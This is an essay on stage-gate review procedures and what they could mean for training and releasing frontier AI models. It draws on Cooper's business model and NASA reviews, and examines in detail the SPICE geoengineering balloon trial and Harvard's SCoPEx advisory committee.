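# Stage-gate reviews of controversial experiments and what they suggest for training and releasing frontier AI models

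## What a stage-gate review is, and what it could govern in AI

A stage-gate review is a procedure for running a project whose cost or danger grows as the work goes on. Managers split the project into stages separated by gates. At each gate, someone reviews the results so far and decides whether the next stage begins, waits or is cancelled. Companies use the procedure to develop products, and NASA uses a version of it to build spacecraft. British research funders borrowed it for SPICE, a geoengineering project that planned to spray water from a balloon 1 km up. It is harder to say whether the procedure would suit frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), partly because the developers fund their own work and mostly review it themselves.

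### Where the procedure comes from

Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada, coined the term "stage-gate". *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) offered the procedure to managers as a new tool for new products, and *The Stage-Gate Model*, also by Cooper, dates the term's first appearance in print to 1988. The idea predates the term, since Cooper elsewhere describes a first generation of such processes in the 1960s, modelled on NASA's.

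The current version starts with a search for ideas, followed by five stages. The team does desk research on a concept, builds a business case, develops a prototype, tests it with customers and launches the product. Before each stage there is a gate, where the team presents deliverables agreed on beforehand, such as trial results or a financial forecast. The gatekeepers, senior managers from several departments, use these to judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and whether it is still worth doing. They then start the next stage (Go), end the project (Kill), pause it (Hold) or send the team back to redo the work (Recycle).

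A Go decision comes with a budget, staff, a timetable and the date of the next gate, so the company releases its money in steps. Cooper compares this to five-card stud poker, where the bets rise as the players see more cards. Suppose three stages cost £1 million, £5 million and £50 million, and the second exposes a fatal flaw. A company that stops at the next gate has lost £6 million, while one that committed everything at the start stands to lose £56 million. The saving depends on finding the flaw before the most expensive stage. For dangerous research, the harm must also come late for the gates to prevent it, but a pathogen can escape during a cheap early experiment.

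Inside a company, the gatekeepers also control the money and staff that the team needs, so they can easily enforce a "no" by withholding them. An outside panel starts without this control.

Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used his stage-gate system, and a global survey that put the share using it or something similar at about 54%. Firms also reported shorter development times, often by 30%. Cooper is not a neutral source, since he holds the trademark in Canada and Europe. The larger problem is that this research measures commercial success, so a gate could do very well on that measure and still let something dangerous through. The studies Cooper draws on in *Best Practices in the Idea‐to‐Launch* examined why some products sell and others fail, and found causes such as a distinctive product, early definition and adequate resources.

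### Advice, decisions, money and prohibition

In a company, gatekeepers assess a project, decide whether it continues and control its funding. Elsewhere, different people often hold these powers, and many arguments about "oversight" go wrong because the speakers have different powers in mind.

NASA separates advice from decision-making. Under *NPR 7120.5*, the agency's rules for managing its programs and projects, an independent Standing Review Board takes part in most of the major reviews, under strict conflict-of-interest procedures. The board's chair and the project manager then brief the management councils. Board members can object, but they cannot stop a mission. A single official, the Decision Authority, determines whether the project moves to its next phase and signs a memorandum that sets out the cost and schedule commitments. For the top category of projects, that official is normally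 NASA's Associate Administrator.

Withholding money is a different power. It stops a team that has no other source of funds but does very little to a team with a rich patron. Three public research councils funded SPICE, which gave them a power over it that no public body has over a company funded by investors and sales.

A regulator can legally forbid the work no matter who funds it, but a lot of regulation doesn't go that far. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety policy that they write and apply themselves.

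In the United States, the lines between these powers blurred during 2026. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to choose which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, yet a White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases. A company therefore has to guess whether such a request is advice or a prohibition. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing, although the administration had not published the framework behind it.

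Before anyone can advise or decide on a project, someone has to determine that it must go to review. This step, called referral, gets less attention than the panels do, but panels review only the projects referred to them.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a plan and a budget. In the training run, many processors adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The longest part of the run is usually pretraining on a vast body of data. The table lists each stage, from planning to general release, and the question reviewers would settle at the gate that ends it.

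| Stage | What happens | Question at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer chooses the model's size, data and computing budget | May the training run begin? |
| Training run | Processors adjust the weights; staff save snapshots along the way | May the run continue, or may its product go to testing? |
| Testing | Staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold | May employees use the model for real work? |
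| Internal deployment | The developer uses the model inside the company, often for research on the next one | May anyone outside have access? |
| Limited release | Selected partners use the model | May everyone have access? |
| General release | Customers and the public use the model | Should the developer restrict or withdraw it? |

In practice, companies test models during training, between training and release, and after release, and employees may already be using a model before testers have finished with it. A gate in the middle of a training run is at least technically possible, because a reviewer could examine snapshots of the weights saved at set points during development. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes these snapshots in its list of evidence for auditors.

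Anthropic recently stopped at the first gate, before training began. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend. He adds that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the disclosure came in a sequel to a September essay in which he had called for a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic made this decision itself, so the example shows that a developer can stop before a training run, but not whether an outsider could make a developer stop.

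Limited release has become a separate stage. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 but gave only a handful of partners access. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company declined to release the model publicly on the grounds that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders find hardest to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that it matters because it affects later public releases. A company that uses its best model for AI research is shaping which models the public will get, and how soon, while nobody outside can scrutinise the choice. The paper also notes that where rules cover "deployment" but exempt "research", a company can describe a working internal system as research. Some law does cover internal use. *Internal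 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the clause of Senate Bill 53 that tells large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Still, a stage-gate review held only before general release would leave decisions about internal deployment to the developer.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

AI companies already have something like gates on paper. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards different capabilities require and when the developer will hold a model back. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Other common thresholds concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. An evaluation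 is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and the developer uses the results to judge whether the model is near a threshold. In Cooper's terms, the thresholds are the criteria and the evaluation results are the deliverables, though the company usually makes the gate decision itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. By METR's lists, six companies have both, and one, Cohere, has neither. So a framework may contain a gate before release but none before or during training, or the reverse.

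The criteria are also less settled for AI than for spacecraft. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no stable scientific consensus in the field, and judged that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. Without an agreed standard, a review panel has to debate the standard while deciding a difficult case, probably under pressure from a launch date.

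### What "halted" can mean

"Halted" can refer to at least five different events. A body with the authority to decide may refuse the next stage outright, which Cooper calls a Kill. It may postpone the stage, with or without setting a date to try again. Or it may give a conditional pass, which means the project will meet a criterion only once the team does more work or provides more information.

Conditional passes are a normal part of the procedure. NASA calls the conditions "liens" and requires teams to clear them within an agreed time (*NASA Program/Project Life Cycle*). The SPICE reviewers also gave a conditional pass. According to Macnaghten (2023), *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, the balloon trial passed two of five criteria, safety and regulatory compliance, and "passed pending" on the other three, which covered public communication, future uses and public views. Outsiders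 can easily mistake a conditional pass for a refusal, since neither lets the balloon launch right away.

A project can also stop without a verdict. Its team may withdraw it, for reasons related to the review or not, or it may lose its funding because a funder withholds the money or loses interest.

The historical cases differ in who stopped the work and how. The SPICE team withdrew its own balloon trial. In 2014, the US government withheld federal funds to pause some gain-of-function research, a field whose disputed experiments could make pathogens more dangerous to people. Neither was a plain refusal by an outside panel, so they offer limited evidence about the power of panels. The SPICE withdrawal is evidence about the pressures on the team, and perhaps about what a review revealed. The funding pause shows what happens to scientists who depend on the funder, so it is a poor guide to a company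 with private investors.

The number of projects a gate stops is a crude measure of its value, because a good gate might improve every project and end none. The internal-audit proposal has a better test, in which auditors look for documented instances where a company's framework halted a decision or "materially altered" it. This would catch conditional passes as well as refusals. An auditor who found no such instance in several years would have reason to suspect that the gate had no effect, though the developer could also have learned what would pass and planned accordingly.

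### The kinds of evidence

The ideal study would send some dangerous projects through gates, let comparable ones proceed without them, and count the accidents in each group. Nobody has done this, so the available evidence is a mixture of different kinds, each with its own weakness.

- Participants' accounts give the reasons behind a decision, which minutes and press releases tend to omit. The people writing them have reputations tied up in how the story comes out.
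- Comparisons of cases can show whether a pattern holds beyond one project. There are few cases, though, and they differ in so many ways at once that almost any difference in outcome has several explanations.
- Official records and audits are harder to colour after the fact. They cover what officials chose to write down, and they are thinnest on the projects that nobody referred for review.
- In experiments on decision-makers, researchers can change one feature of a decision and watch the effect, so this is the best evidence about causes. The stakes are usually imaginary, and a participant who abandons a fictional product loses nothing by it.
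- Observation of AI companies and governments deals with the right subject. But companies select what they disclose, some of the rest reaches the public through unnamed sources (CNBC's July report relied on two), and a description can be out of date within months.
- Testing a model produces results that other people can check. A success shows that the model has an ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the way to draw it out.
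- Formal reasoning, including simple calculation, makes clear what follows from a set of assumptions, such as how much a gate saves if it catches a given share of dangerous models. Somebody still has to supply the share, and for frontier AI that number is mostly guesswork.

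## The SPICE balloon trial, as its participants describe it

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) never launched its balloon. An outside panel had reviewed the trial beforehand, but it is hard to establish whether the panel stopped it, partly because nearly everyone who has written about the case in detail also took part in it.

Owen, who describes the trial in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (2014), drafted the review's criteria, watched the panel apply them and advised on what to do afterwards. Stilgoe's *Experiment Earth* draws on three years of social research alongside the SPICE scientists. Matt Watson, the Bristol University volcanologist who led the project, kept a blog. In *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (2016), Murphy, Parry and Walls noted that the only critical accounts came from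 scholars who were directly involved, and interviewed five people who had been at the review. The interviews help, but the interviewees were also participants, recalling a meeting from about 18 months earlier, and Owen and the panel's chair both commented on the paper.

The participants' accounts are good evidence of what people argued about and how they understood a decision, especially where opponents agree, but they can't show what would have happened without the review. Several participants also had an interest in defending a theory of research governance, and others had an interest in defending an invention.

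### A condition on the money

In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, called for a ten-year programme of geoengineering research. In response, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, and two sister councils held a "sandpit" from 15 to 19 March 2010. At a sandpit, scientists who may never have met form teams, invent projects and compete for a fixed pot of money within a week, with help from advisers called mentors.

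The format gave participants little chance to reconsider. According to Murphy and colleagues, the organisers selected only two social scientists, and the council that funds social science had decided not to join. One engineer later told Stilgoe that his group had arrived knowing nothing about climate science and even less about handling charged political and ethical questions.

SPICE received a £1.6 million grant to study which particles might reflect sunlight from the stratosphere, how to get them up there and what they would do to the climate. The testbed was part of the work on getting the particles up there. Engineers planned to tether a helium balloon 1 km above an airfield, pump about 150 litres of water (two baths' worth) up a hose and spray it out. They hoped to improve their computer models of a 20 km version by watching how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. Stilgoe reports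 that a mentor suggested going outdoors, and that the engineers doubted they would learn much from it but expected it to get attention.

Two university ethics committees cleared the plan. The first replied that the project met the standards because it involved no animals or human subjects. The second agreed and welcomed the team's plans to talk to people living near the site. Both followed their own rules. Research ethics committees mainly protect the subjects of an experiment, so Britain's first field test of a geoengineering technology could pass review without a discussion of geoengineering.

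One of the mentors advised EPSRC that the test might need closer scrutiny, and the councils made the testbed's funds depend on a stage-gate review. A sandpit participant told Murphy and colleagues that the ethical questions were raised at the start of the week, then lost, and returned only at "the final hurdle", once the funders saw what they had paid for. No rule required this step, and with different mentors it might not have happened.

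The condition applied to a fairly small share of the project. EPSRC put the cost of the work package containing the testbed at about £500,000, and Stilgoe puts the testbed itself at roughly a tenth of the whole budget. The modelling and laboratory work went ahead regardless.

### Five criteria and a panel

In November 2010 the councils met the SPICE team and several social scientists to decide how the gate would work. Owen remembers a lively discussion that reached no consensus. He then drew up the criteria, basing them partly on responsible innovation, an approach to research policy he was developing with Stilgoe and Phil Macnaghten, the sociologist who would chair the panel.

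Responsible innovation has four dimensions, defined in slides on the US National Academies website. Anticipation means describing the possible effects of research, intended or not. Reflexivity means researchers examine their own commitments and assumptions. Inclusion means deliberating with stakeholders, users and the wider public. Responsiveness means answering questions from outside and being able to change course.

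The table gives the criteria with the panel's verdicts and the further work that the councils then required, as Stilgoe lists them.

| Criterion | Verdict | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks, which are acceptable | Pass | None |
| 2. The test complies with the relevant regulations | Pass | None |
| 3. The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on this | Pass pending | A communications strategy, a commitment to two-way communication and a briefing on "sticky questions" |
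| 4. The team has described future applications and their impacts, and has a way to review them as information emerges | Pass pending | More on the milestones and questions to deal with before the test, and a literature review covering the social and ethical side of reflecting sunlight |
| 5. The team has identified ways to understand what the public and stakeholders think of those applications and impacts | Pass pending | A map of stakeholders, meetings with them, and a check that the main ones knew about the test |

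The further work did not involve changing the balloon, the hose or the water. The criteria also did not set how much engagement would be enough. On a literal reading, a team could meet the fifth criterion by having a plan to find out what people thought, regardless of what their views were.

The criteria also correspond only loosely to the four dimensions. Owen attaches reflexivity to all five criteria and responsiveness to none. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten later set out the full framework in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). The Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, explains in a review of that paper that the gate itself was meant to supply the responsiveness. The three developed their ideas while working on SPICE, so the case illustrates the framework but is not an independent test of it.

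The panel met on 15 June 2011 at Imperial College London. Its members were the sociologists Macnaghten and Brian Wynne, the atmospheric scientist Gordon McFiggans, the aerospace engineer Guglielmo Aglietti, and Duncan McLaren, an adviser to an environmental group who had spoken at the sandpit as head of Friends of the Earth Scotland. All five came from outside the project, but Macnaghten had a connection to the funder, having sat on the EPSRC advisory panel that encouraged the council to take up responsible innovation. For each criterion, the panel could recommend a pass, a pass pending further information, or a fail, but the councils kept the final decision.

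Owen writes that, at the start of the meeting, the councils also told the panel not to discuss whether SPICE should have been funded at all. He and many others considered this a distinct limitation, and he believes the process would have been better and more legitimate if the councils had applied the same thinking before the sandpit. The councils' position has some merit, because scientists can hardly plan if each review may reopen the original grant. But the rule meant that the panel could ask how the team would explain its purpose, not whether the purpose was good, and over the next few months it was the purpose that people objected to.

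### What people objected to

The engineers' own risk assessment listed a bird strike, a jammed winch and a tether that might break loose. The panel found the safety case convincing, and so did the trial's opponents. Stilgoe interviewed environmental groups, scientists and others outside the project, and almost none of them disputed that the local risks were negligible. One told him that the risk lay in the reason for doing the trial, not in the trial itself. The agreement about local safety is probably the most secure finding in the participants' accounts, since campaigners would have gained from alleging a danger and didn't.

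Campaigners objected to the hose's purpose. A 1 km hose that sprays water has little use except as a step towards a 20 km hose that sprays something else. They argued that by building one, Britain would signal that it was preparing an alternative to cutting emissions, and that this kind of research creates a group of people who favour using the result. The engineers reasonably answered that people already discussed stratospheric balloons as if they would work, and that if no available material could hold up such a hose, it was better to find out now than in twenty years. Some campaigners accepted this logic but did not think it described this test. One said that nobody launches an experiment on this scale to discover that it doesn't work.

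Some scientists who favoured geoengineering research also disliked the trial. David Keith, a Harvard professor who later helped lead an American balloon project called SCoPEx, complained that the test would only make delivery, which was already cheap, a little cheaper. He thought the serious unknowns were the environmental risks and who would be in control. I think this is the more damaging criticism, because hardly any result from the testbed could have counted against geoengineering. If the hose had failed, advocates could have turned to aircraft.

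Members of the public took a milder view, at least when researchers gave them time to think. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013) describes workshops that Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues ran for the review with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached a cross-section of the population in public places and mentioned climate change but not geoengineering. Each group met for a day and a half. On the first day, participants discussed climate change and heard about four geoengineering methods, including putting particles in the stratosphere. They then went home and told a friend or relative what they had learned. On the second day, they heard about the SPICE test, drew up their own questions and put them to one of the project's engineers.

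Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, provided it was safe and SPICE was fully open about it, but very few were fully comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They treated the two as related. Many of their questions were about what would happen after the test, and one participant asked why anyone would develop a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked.

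Pidgeon and colleagues call this a "conditional" or "reluctant" acceptance and warn against reading it as support for geoengineering. Thirty-two people are enough to reveal a range of concerns but too few to show what share of the country holds them. The groups also deliberately excluded committed campaigners, on the understanding that the SPICE team would consult them separately. Presenting the test as a limited piece of engineering may have contributed to the change of mood between the first day and the second. The panel accepted the workshops as meeting the public half of the fifth criterion, but the SPICE team still had to complete the stakeholder half, which included consulting the campaigners.

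### From "pass pending" to postponement

Two days before the panel met, Watson expected a yes or a no. In *Ramifications of the stagegate decision* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, he predicted that a yes would bring accusations of geoengineering by stealth, while a no would mean that political nervousness had defeated "vital science". The panel gave neither answer outright, and the day after the meeting he wrote on the blog that the gate "was passed, pending some further effort".

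At least one panel member understood the verdict differently. In an interview with Murphy and colleagues, this person recalled an agreement that failing one criterion would mean failing the whole review, which put some pressure on the panel to choose "pass pending" over "fail". The scientists then seemed to assume they had passed and only had to produce some paperwork. According to the interviewee, the panel meant that the scientists would pass if the further work proved adequate.

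This is one person's recollection, but the incentive it describes is plausible. If a single fail ends a project, reviewers who don't want to end it will choose a softer verdict when one is available, even for work they think inadequate. The scientists then can't tell from the wording whether they are close to passing or close to being cancelled. Another panel member had a more basic complaint, that he had expected to review a geoengineering project and was instead asked to review a balloon. Afterwards he asked EPSRC to give the next meeting something meaningful to assess.

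The misunderstanding became public in September. On the 7th, by Stilgoe's chronology, Macnaghten wrote to EPSRC advising it to postpone the test until the team had dealt with the three outstanding criteria. On the 14th, the SPICE team announced the test at the British Science Festival, with EPSRC's encouragement. The two lead universities and one of the three funding councils said in a press release that the test should take place within the next few months, and cited the stage-gate review as evidence that everyone was acting responsibly. Macnaghten and Owen wrote in November that nobody should have announced a test date before the team had met the criteria (quoted by Watson in *Good governance for geoengineering*, The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011). They also thought the framework should have existed before the project.

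On 26 September EPSRC postponed the test planned for October. The same day it received a letter from more than 50 non-governmental organisations demanding that it cancel the project. Nature's *SPICE put on ice* (2011) reported that the campaign group ETC said the letter had halted the test, while Watson attributed the postponement to the independent review. Stilgoe agrees with Watson, saying that the councils had made their decision before the letter arrived.

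His own chronology makes this less clear. It dates the decision to a meeting on 23 September, the same day the SPICE team warned EPSRC that a letter of objection was likely. So the letter itself can't have caused the postponement, but the prospect of it could have. EPSRC had already had Macnaghten's advice for more than a fortnight, and had helped to publicise the test in that time. The panel gave EPSRC a good reason to postpone, but the council may not have acted on it without the press coverage and the coming letter.

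### The patent application

People at that meeting also learned of a patent application for a system to deliver particles into the atmosphere by balloon. Peter Davidson, an inventor and one of the sandpit's mentors, had filed it on 12 March 2010, three days before the sandpit began. The application also named two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, and Hunt went on to run the balloon work for SPICE.

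The patent office published the application on 23 June 2011, eight days after the panel met, and few people noticed. Stilgoe writes that it came to light while the team was preparing its answers to the "sticky questions", and that Watson heard of it from Marshall Aerospace, a company advising on the testbed. Owen places the discovery after the postponement. Stilgoe's date fits better with Watson's recollection that the team learned the details a year into the project, which started on 1 October 2010. If Stilgoe is right, EPSRC knew about the application when it postponed the test, although its public statement mentioned only the need for more engagement with stakeholders.

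Participants disagreed about whether anyone had behaved badly, as Cressey reported in *Canceled*, a news article for Nature. Davidson insisted that EPSRC had known he might have some intellectual property, and said he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. Hunt called patenting completely normal in engineering and promised any revenue to climate charities. Tim Kruger, another mentor, had known that Davidson was looking into commercial opportunities, but was unhappy to learn that he had applied for a patent. EPSRC appointed two of its own members to investigate. They found no evidence that anyone had used their position to steer public money for personal benefit, but accepted that an observer could perceive a conflict of interest. The council never published their full report, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

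The patent application hurt the project mainly because it described a purpose for the work. The panel had asked the team to describe possible future uses, and two of the team's engineers were already named on an application describing one. If Stilgoe is right about the sticky questions, the stage-gate review contributed something to the discovery of the application. The discovery might have come sooner if one of the five criteria had covered financial interests, or if someone had required the team to declare them to the panel.

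The patent was very little of a legal obstacle. Stephen Salter (2012), an emeritus professor of engineering design at Edinburgh, objected on a geoengineering mailing list that a patent stops other people from profiting but does not stop research. He added that the application covered solid particles, whereas SPICE would have used water. He also thought the team could have learned a lot by pumping water up to the balloon without releasing any.

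### Who stopped the trial

Watson decided against the trial on 26 April 2012, at a meeting with EPSRC and Owen, and announced the decision in mid-May. EPSRC received formal confirmation on 22 May and accepted it. (Pidgeon and colleagues date the cancellation to June and Murphy and colleagues to October, apparently from a later update on EPSRC's website.) The panel had never voted against the trial. The councils had meant to reconvene it before the end of 2011 but never did.

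Watson gave his reasons in a personal statement, which appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* and in full in the exchange that Salter joined. He said there was no international agreement on how to govern such research, and a demonstration of the technology felt "somewhat premature" to him, though he admitted that many in SPICE would disagree. He also said the patent application presented a potentially significant conflict of interest. Working through these issues with stakeholders would take time, and the measurements would become less useful to the modellers as the project went on, so he considered any further postponement a cancellation in practice. He said all the project's partners had agreed to call off the test.

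The lack of regulation explains the least about the timing. Regulation was just as lacking in March 2010, when the team proposed the balloon, and in June 2011, when Watson was calling the work vital, but the gap later came to bother Watson more. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to discourage geoengineering, but the agreement was not binding and made an exception for small, controlled studies.

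Delay is a better candidate. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, Hunt said the team couldn't spend EPSRC's money without a green light and had "had enough of waiting". EPSRC said it was paying for researchers to consult stakeholders and that the work was under way. It's hard to tell from these accounts who was delaying whom. NASA gives its teams an agreed time to meet such conditions, but here the target date passed without anyone having to make a decision. Watson's point that the data were losing value is plausible but hard to check. By Stilgoe's chronology, the project still had almost three years to run, though the end date given there may include a later extension.

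Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to the patent. That may be right, although the team had known about the application for seven months by then. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who directed the sandpit, told Physics World that a project like SPICE had to be "squeaky clean", and flying the balloon after the disclosure would have given its opponents an easy argument. Public pressure probably worked more through such fears than through any order from above. The campaigners had copied their letter to government ministers, but Chris Huhne, the energy and climate secretary, defended geoengineering research in his reply some weeks later.

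The participants tend to give explanations that suit them. Hunt, who is named on the patent application, stressed the funder's slowness. Owen, Stilgoe and Macnaghten, who had built the framework, concluded that it had materially influenced the direction of the research. Their interests don't make them wrong, and their accounts are compatible, but we can't tell from them how much each cause contributed.

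I think the gate delayed the trial but did not end it by itself. Without the gate, the balloon would probably have gone up in October 2011, since the grant covered it and the ethics committees had raised no objection. Issues in Science and Technology's *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research* likewise describes the postponement as following the panel's recommendation. The delay then gave the patent dispute time to damage the trial. The delay held only because the councils controlled the money.

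The review may also have changed Watson's mind. He began it convinced that the test was safe and that a refusal would be a failure of nerve, but eleven months later he thought the test was premature. In between, he faced the panel's questions, read the campaigners' letter and learned about his colleagues' patent application. He has not said which of these influenced him most.

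## Later climate experiments: a committee's record and comparisons across cases

SPICE was a single project with a single panel, so its outcome could have depended heavily on its funder's habits and an awkward patent application. Later experiments allow some comparison. Harvard University appointed an outside committee for its own balloon project in 2019, and in almost five years the balloon never flew. In 2024 a team in California began an experiment without a committee, and the local city council ended it about two months later. A few other teams have finished their experiments, sometimes after a review and sometimes before critics had heard of them.

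### Harvard's committee

Researchers at Harvard proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) in 2014. Its leaders, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted a balloon to carry a gondola with propellers into the stratosphere, release a small plume of particles there and record how the plume mixed and spread. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* gives the planned load as 100 g to 2 kg, mainly calcium carbonate, the chief ingredient of chalk. Shuchi Talati points out in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) that an ordinary plane flight releases more. She sat on the project's advisory committee and later co-chaired it. As with SPICE, insiders wrote most of the detailed accounts of SCoPEx.

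Harvard appointed the committee in 2019 to advise its Vice Provost for Research and the team on whether the experiment could proceed, and on what conditions. According to a summary of the *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* by DSG, a nonprofit that Talati founded, the university asked about the quality and importance of the science, the risks, how well the team managed them, and what stakeholder engagement the project needed. The committee could add other issues. Its remit was wider than the SPICE panel's because members could ask whether the experiment was worth doing.

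They had no model to copy, and eventually settled on five reviews:

- The engineering review covered the safety of the equipment.
- The financial review covered the project's money, including conflicts of interest, which SPICE's criteria had left out.
- The legal review checked that the team complied with the law.
- The scientific review judged the merit of the experiment.
- The review of societal engagement dealt with how the team should consult the people affected. According to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, it took up much of the committee's time.

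The committee drew up four principles for engagement, which UC Santa Cruz (2024) lists in a profile of another co-chair, Sikina Jinnah. The principles are to start as early as possible, include social scientists while designing the research, avoid presuming what a community will worry about, and have a plan that responds to the worries people raise.

Some supporters of the research also criticised the framework. SilverLining, a nonprofit that promotes work on solar geoengineering, called for more independent scientific review and more use of existing US government mechanisms in its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*. Four years later it backed the Californian experiment that had no committee.

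### The flight in Sweden

In December 2020 the committee announced that the team wanted to fly its balloon from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The notice, *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement* (Klimp, 2020), describes a test of the winch, propellers, power supply and communications. The balloon would carry no particles and no device for releasing them. Even so, the team promised not to fly without a formal recommendation from the committee.

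The committee's role was formally advisory, but this promise came close to giving it a veto. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that would launch the balloon, accepted this. Its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* called the committee's approval "a basic prerequisite" for the flight.

The committee planned to finish its financial, legal and technical reviews by 15 February 2021 and then recommend for or against. The timetable did not include public engagement. *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the researchers and the committee had meant to invite public opinion once the particle tests began. The June flight was a hardware check, and they apparently expected everyone else to see it that way.

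On 8 February a group of environmental organisations complained to three Swedish ministers in a letter (Geoengineering Monitor, *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, 2021). On 24 February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, wrote to the committee and demanded that it cancel the flight. Oksanen (2023), in *Dimming the midnight sun?*, found that the council had learned of the plan from campaigners against geoengineering and that nobody from Harvard had told it.

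In its own summary, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council stressed the risk of catastrophe from putting particles in the stratosphere and the failure to consult the Saami or Swedish society. According to Oksanen, both letters also warned that the technology would weaken the pressure to cut emissions, and that temperatures could jump if someone started using it and then stopped.

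The council also objected that almost all the reviewers were citizens or residents of the United States. The committee's draft engagement plan said that no research project should have to answer questions about whether geoengineering might discourage emission cuts, or about who would decide on its use. The committee had a reasonable argument, because a small experiment can't settle how the world would govern geoengineering. But those were the questions the objectors cared about, and a similar limit had caused trouble for the SPICE panel.

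In March the committee advised Harvard to suspend all equipment flights in Sweden until the committee could make a final recommendation based on "robust and inclusive public engagement" there (text printed in The Watchers, 2021). On 31 March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. According to AFP (2021), the company said it had spoken with experts, stakeholders and Harvard, and the committee expected a delay until 2022.

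Accounts differ on who stopped the flight. Talati writes that the researchers called it off because of the Saami opposition and the committee's advice, whereas Oksanen writes that the council directly influenced the launch company. SRM360 names the Swedish government, presumably because the state owns that company. These accounts are mostly compatible. The committee advised postponing the flight, with a condition attached, after the letters were written. If nobody had written, the committee would probably have decided on the flight without asking anyone in Sweden.

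### How SCoPEx ended

The condition proved hard to meet. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) reports that the team found the committee's ideas about engagement vague and too restrictive. The two sides compromised on a plan for an independent group to ask people near the launch site about their local concerns and how such research should be governed, but this consultation never took place. Meanwhile, the Saami Council had widened its campaign from one flight to the whole project, and more than 30 indigenous organisations signed its letter to Harvard.

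The researchers considered moving to a site in the United States. Two Harvard vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, later disclosed in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the researchers had told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. The committee, in its statement, gave the date as "late 2023". On 18 March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and the committee published its final report and dissolved. Keutsch told reporters it was time to focus on other research. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) attributes the cancellation to problems with public engagement and several technical issues.

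The committee appears never to have ruled on a particle release. Neither its closing statement nor Harvard's mentions such a ruling, and Jinnah's account implies there wasn't one. She told UC Santa Cruz that she and some other members would have needed further work on engagement before they could recommend going ahead. The only flight the committee is known to have advised on would not have released any material.

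In its closing statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) also recommended that Harvard identify "clear criteria and decision points for a launch". A stage-gate review starts by setting these. After nearly five years, the committee had a framework for reviewing the experiment but apparently no agreed standard for allowing it to start.

### What the members found difficult

In August 2024, ten members described the tensions in an article in *Science*, *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract concludes that more standardised or centralised governance, set up in advance, could lessen these tensions. One of the ten, Louise Bedsworth, listed her own lessons the same week in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, on Legal Planet.

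Her main complaint was that Harvard created the committee several years after SCoPEx had begun, so the members had no influence on the early choices. To outsiders, the committee looked like an afterthought or, at worst, a device for justifying the project. Talati adds that the team had originally planned a domestic experiment, so the committee inherited both a finished design and a decision to move the experiment abroad.

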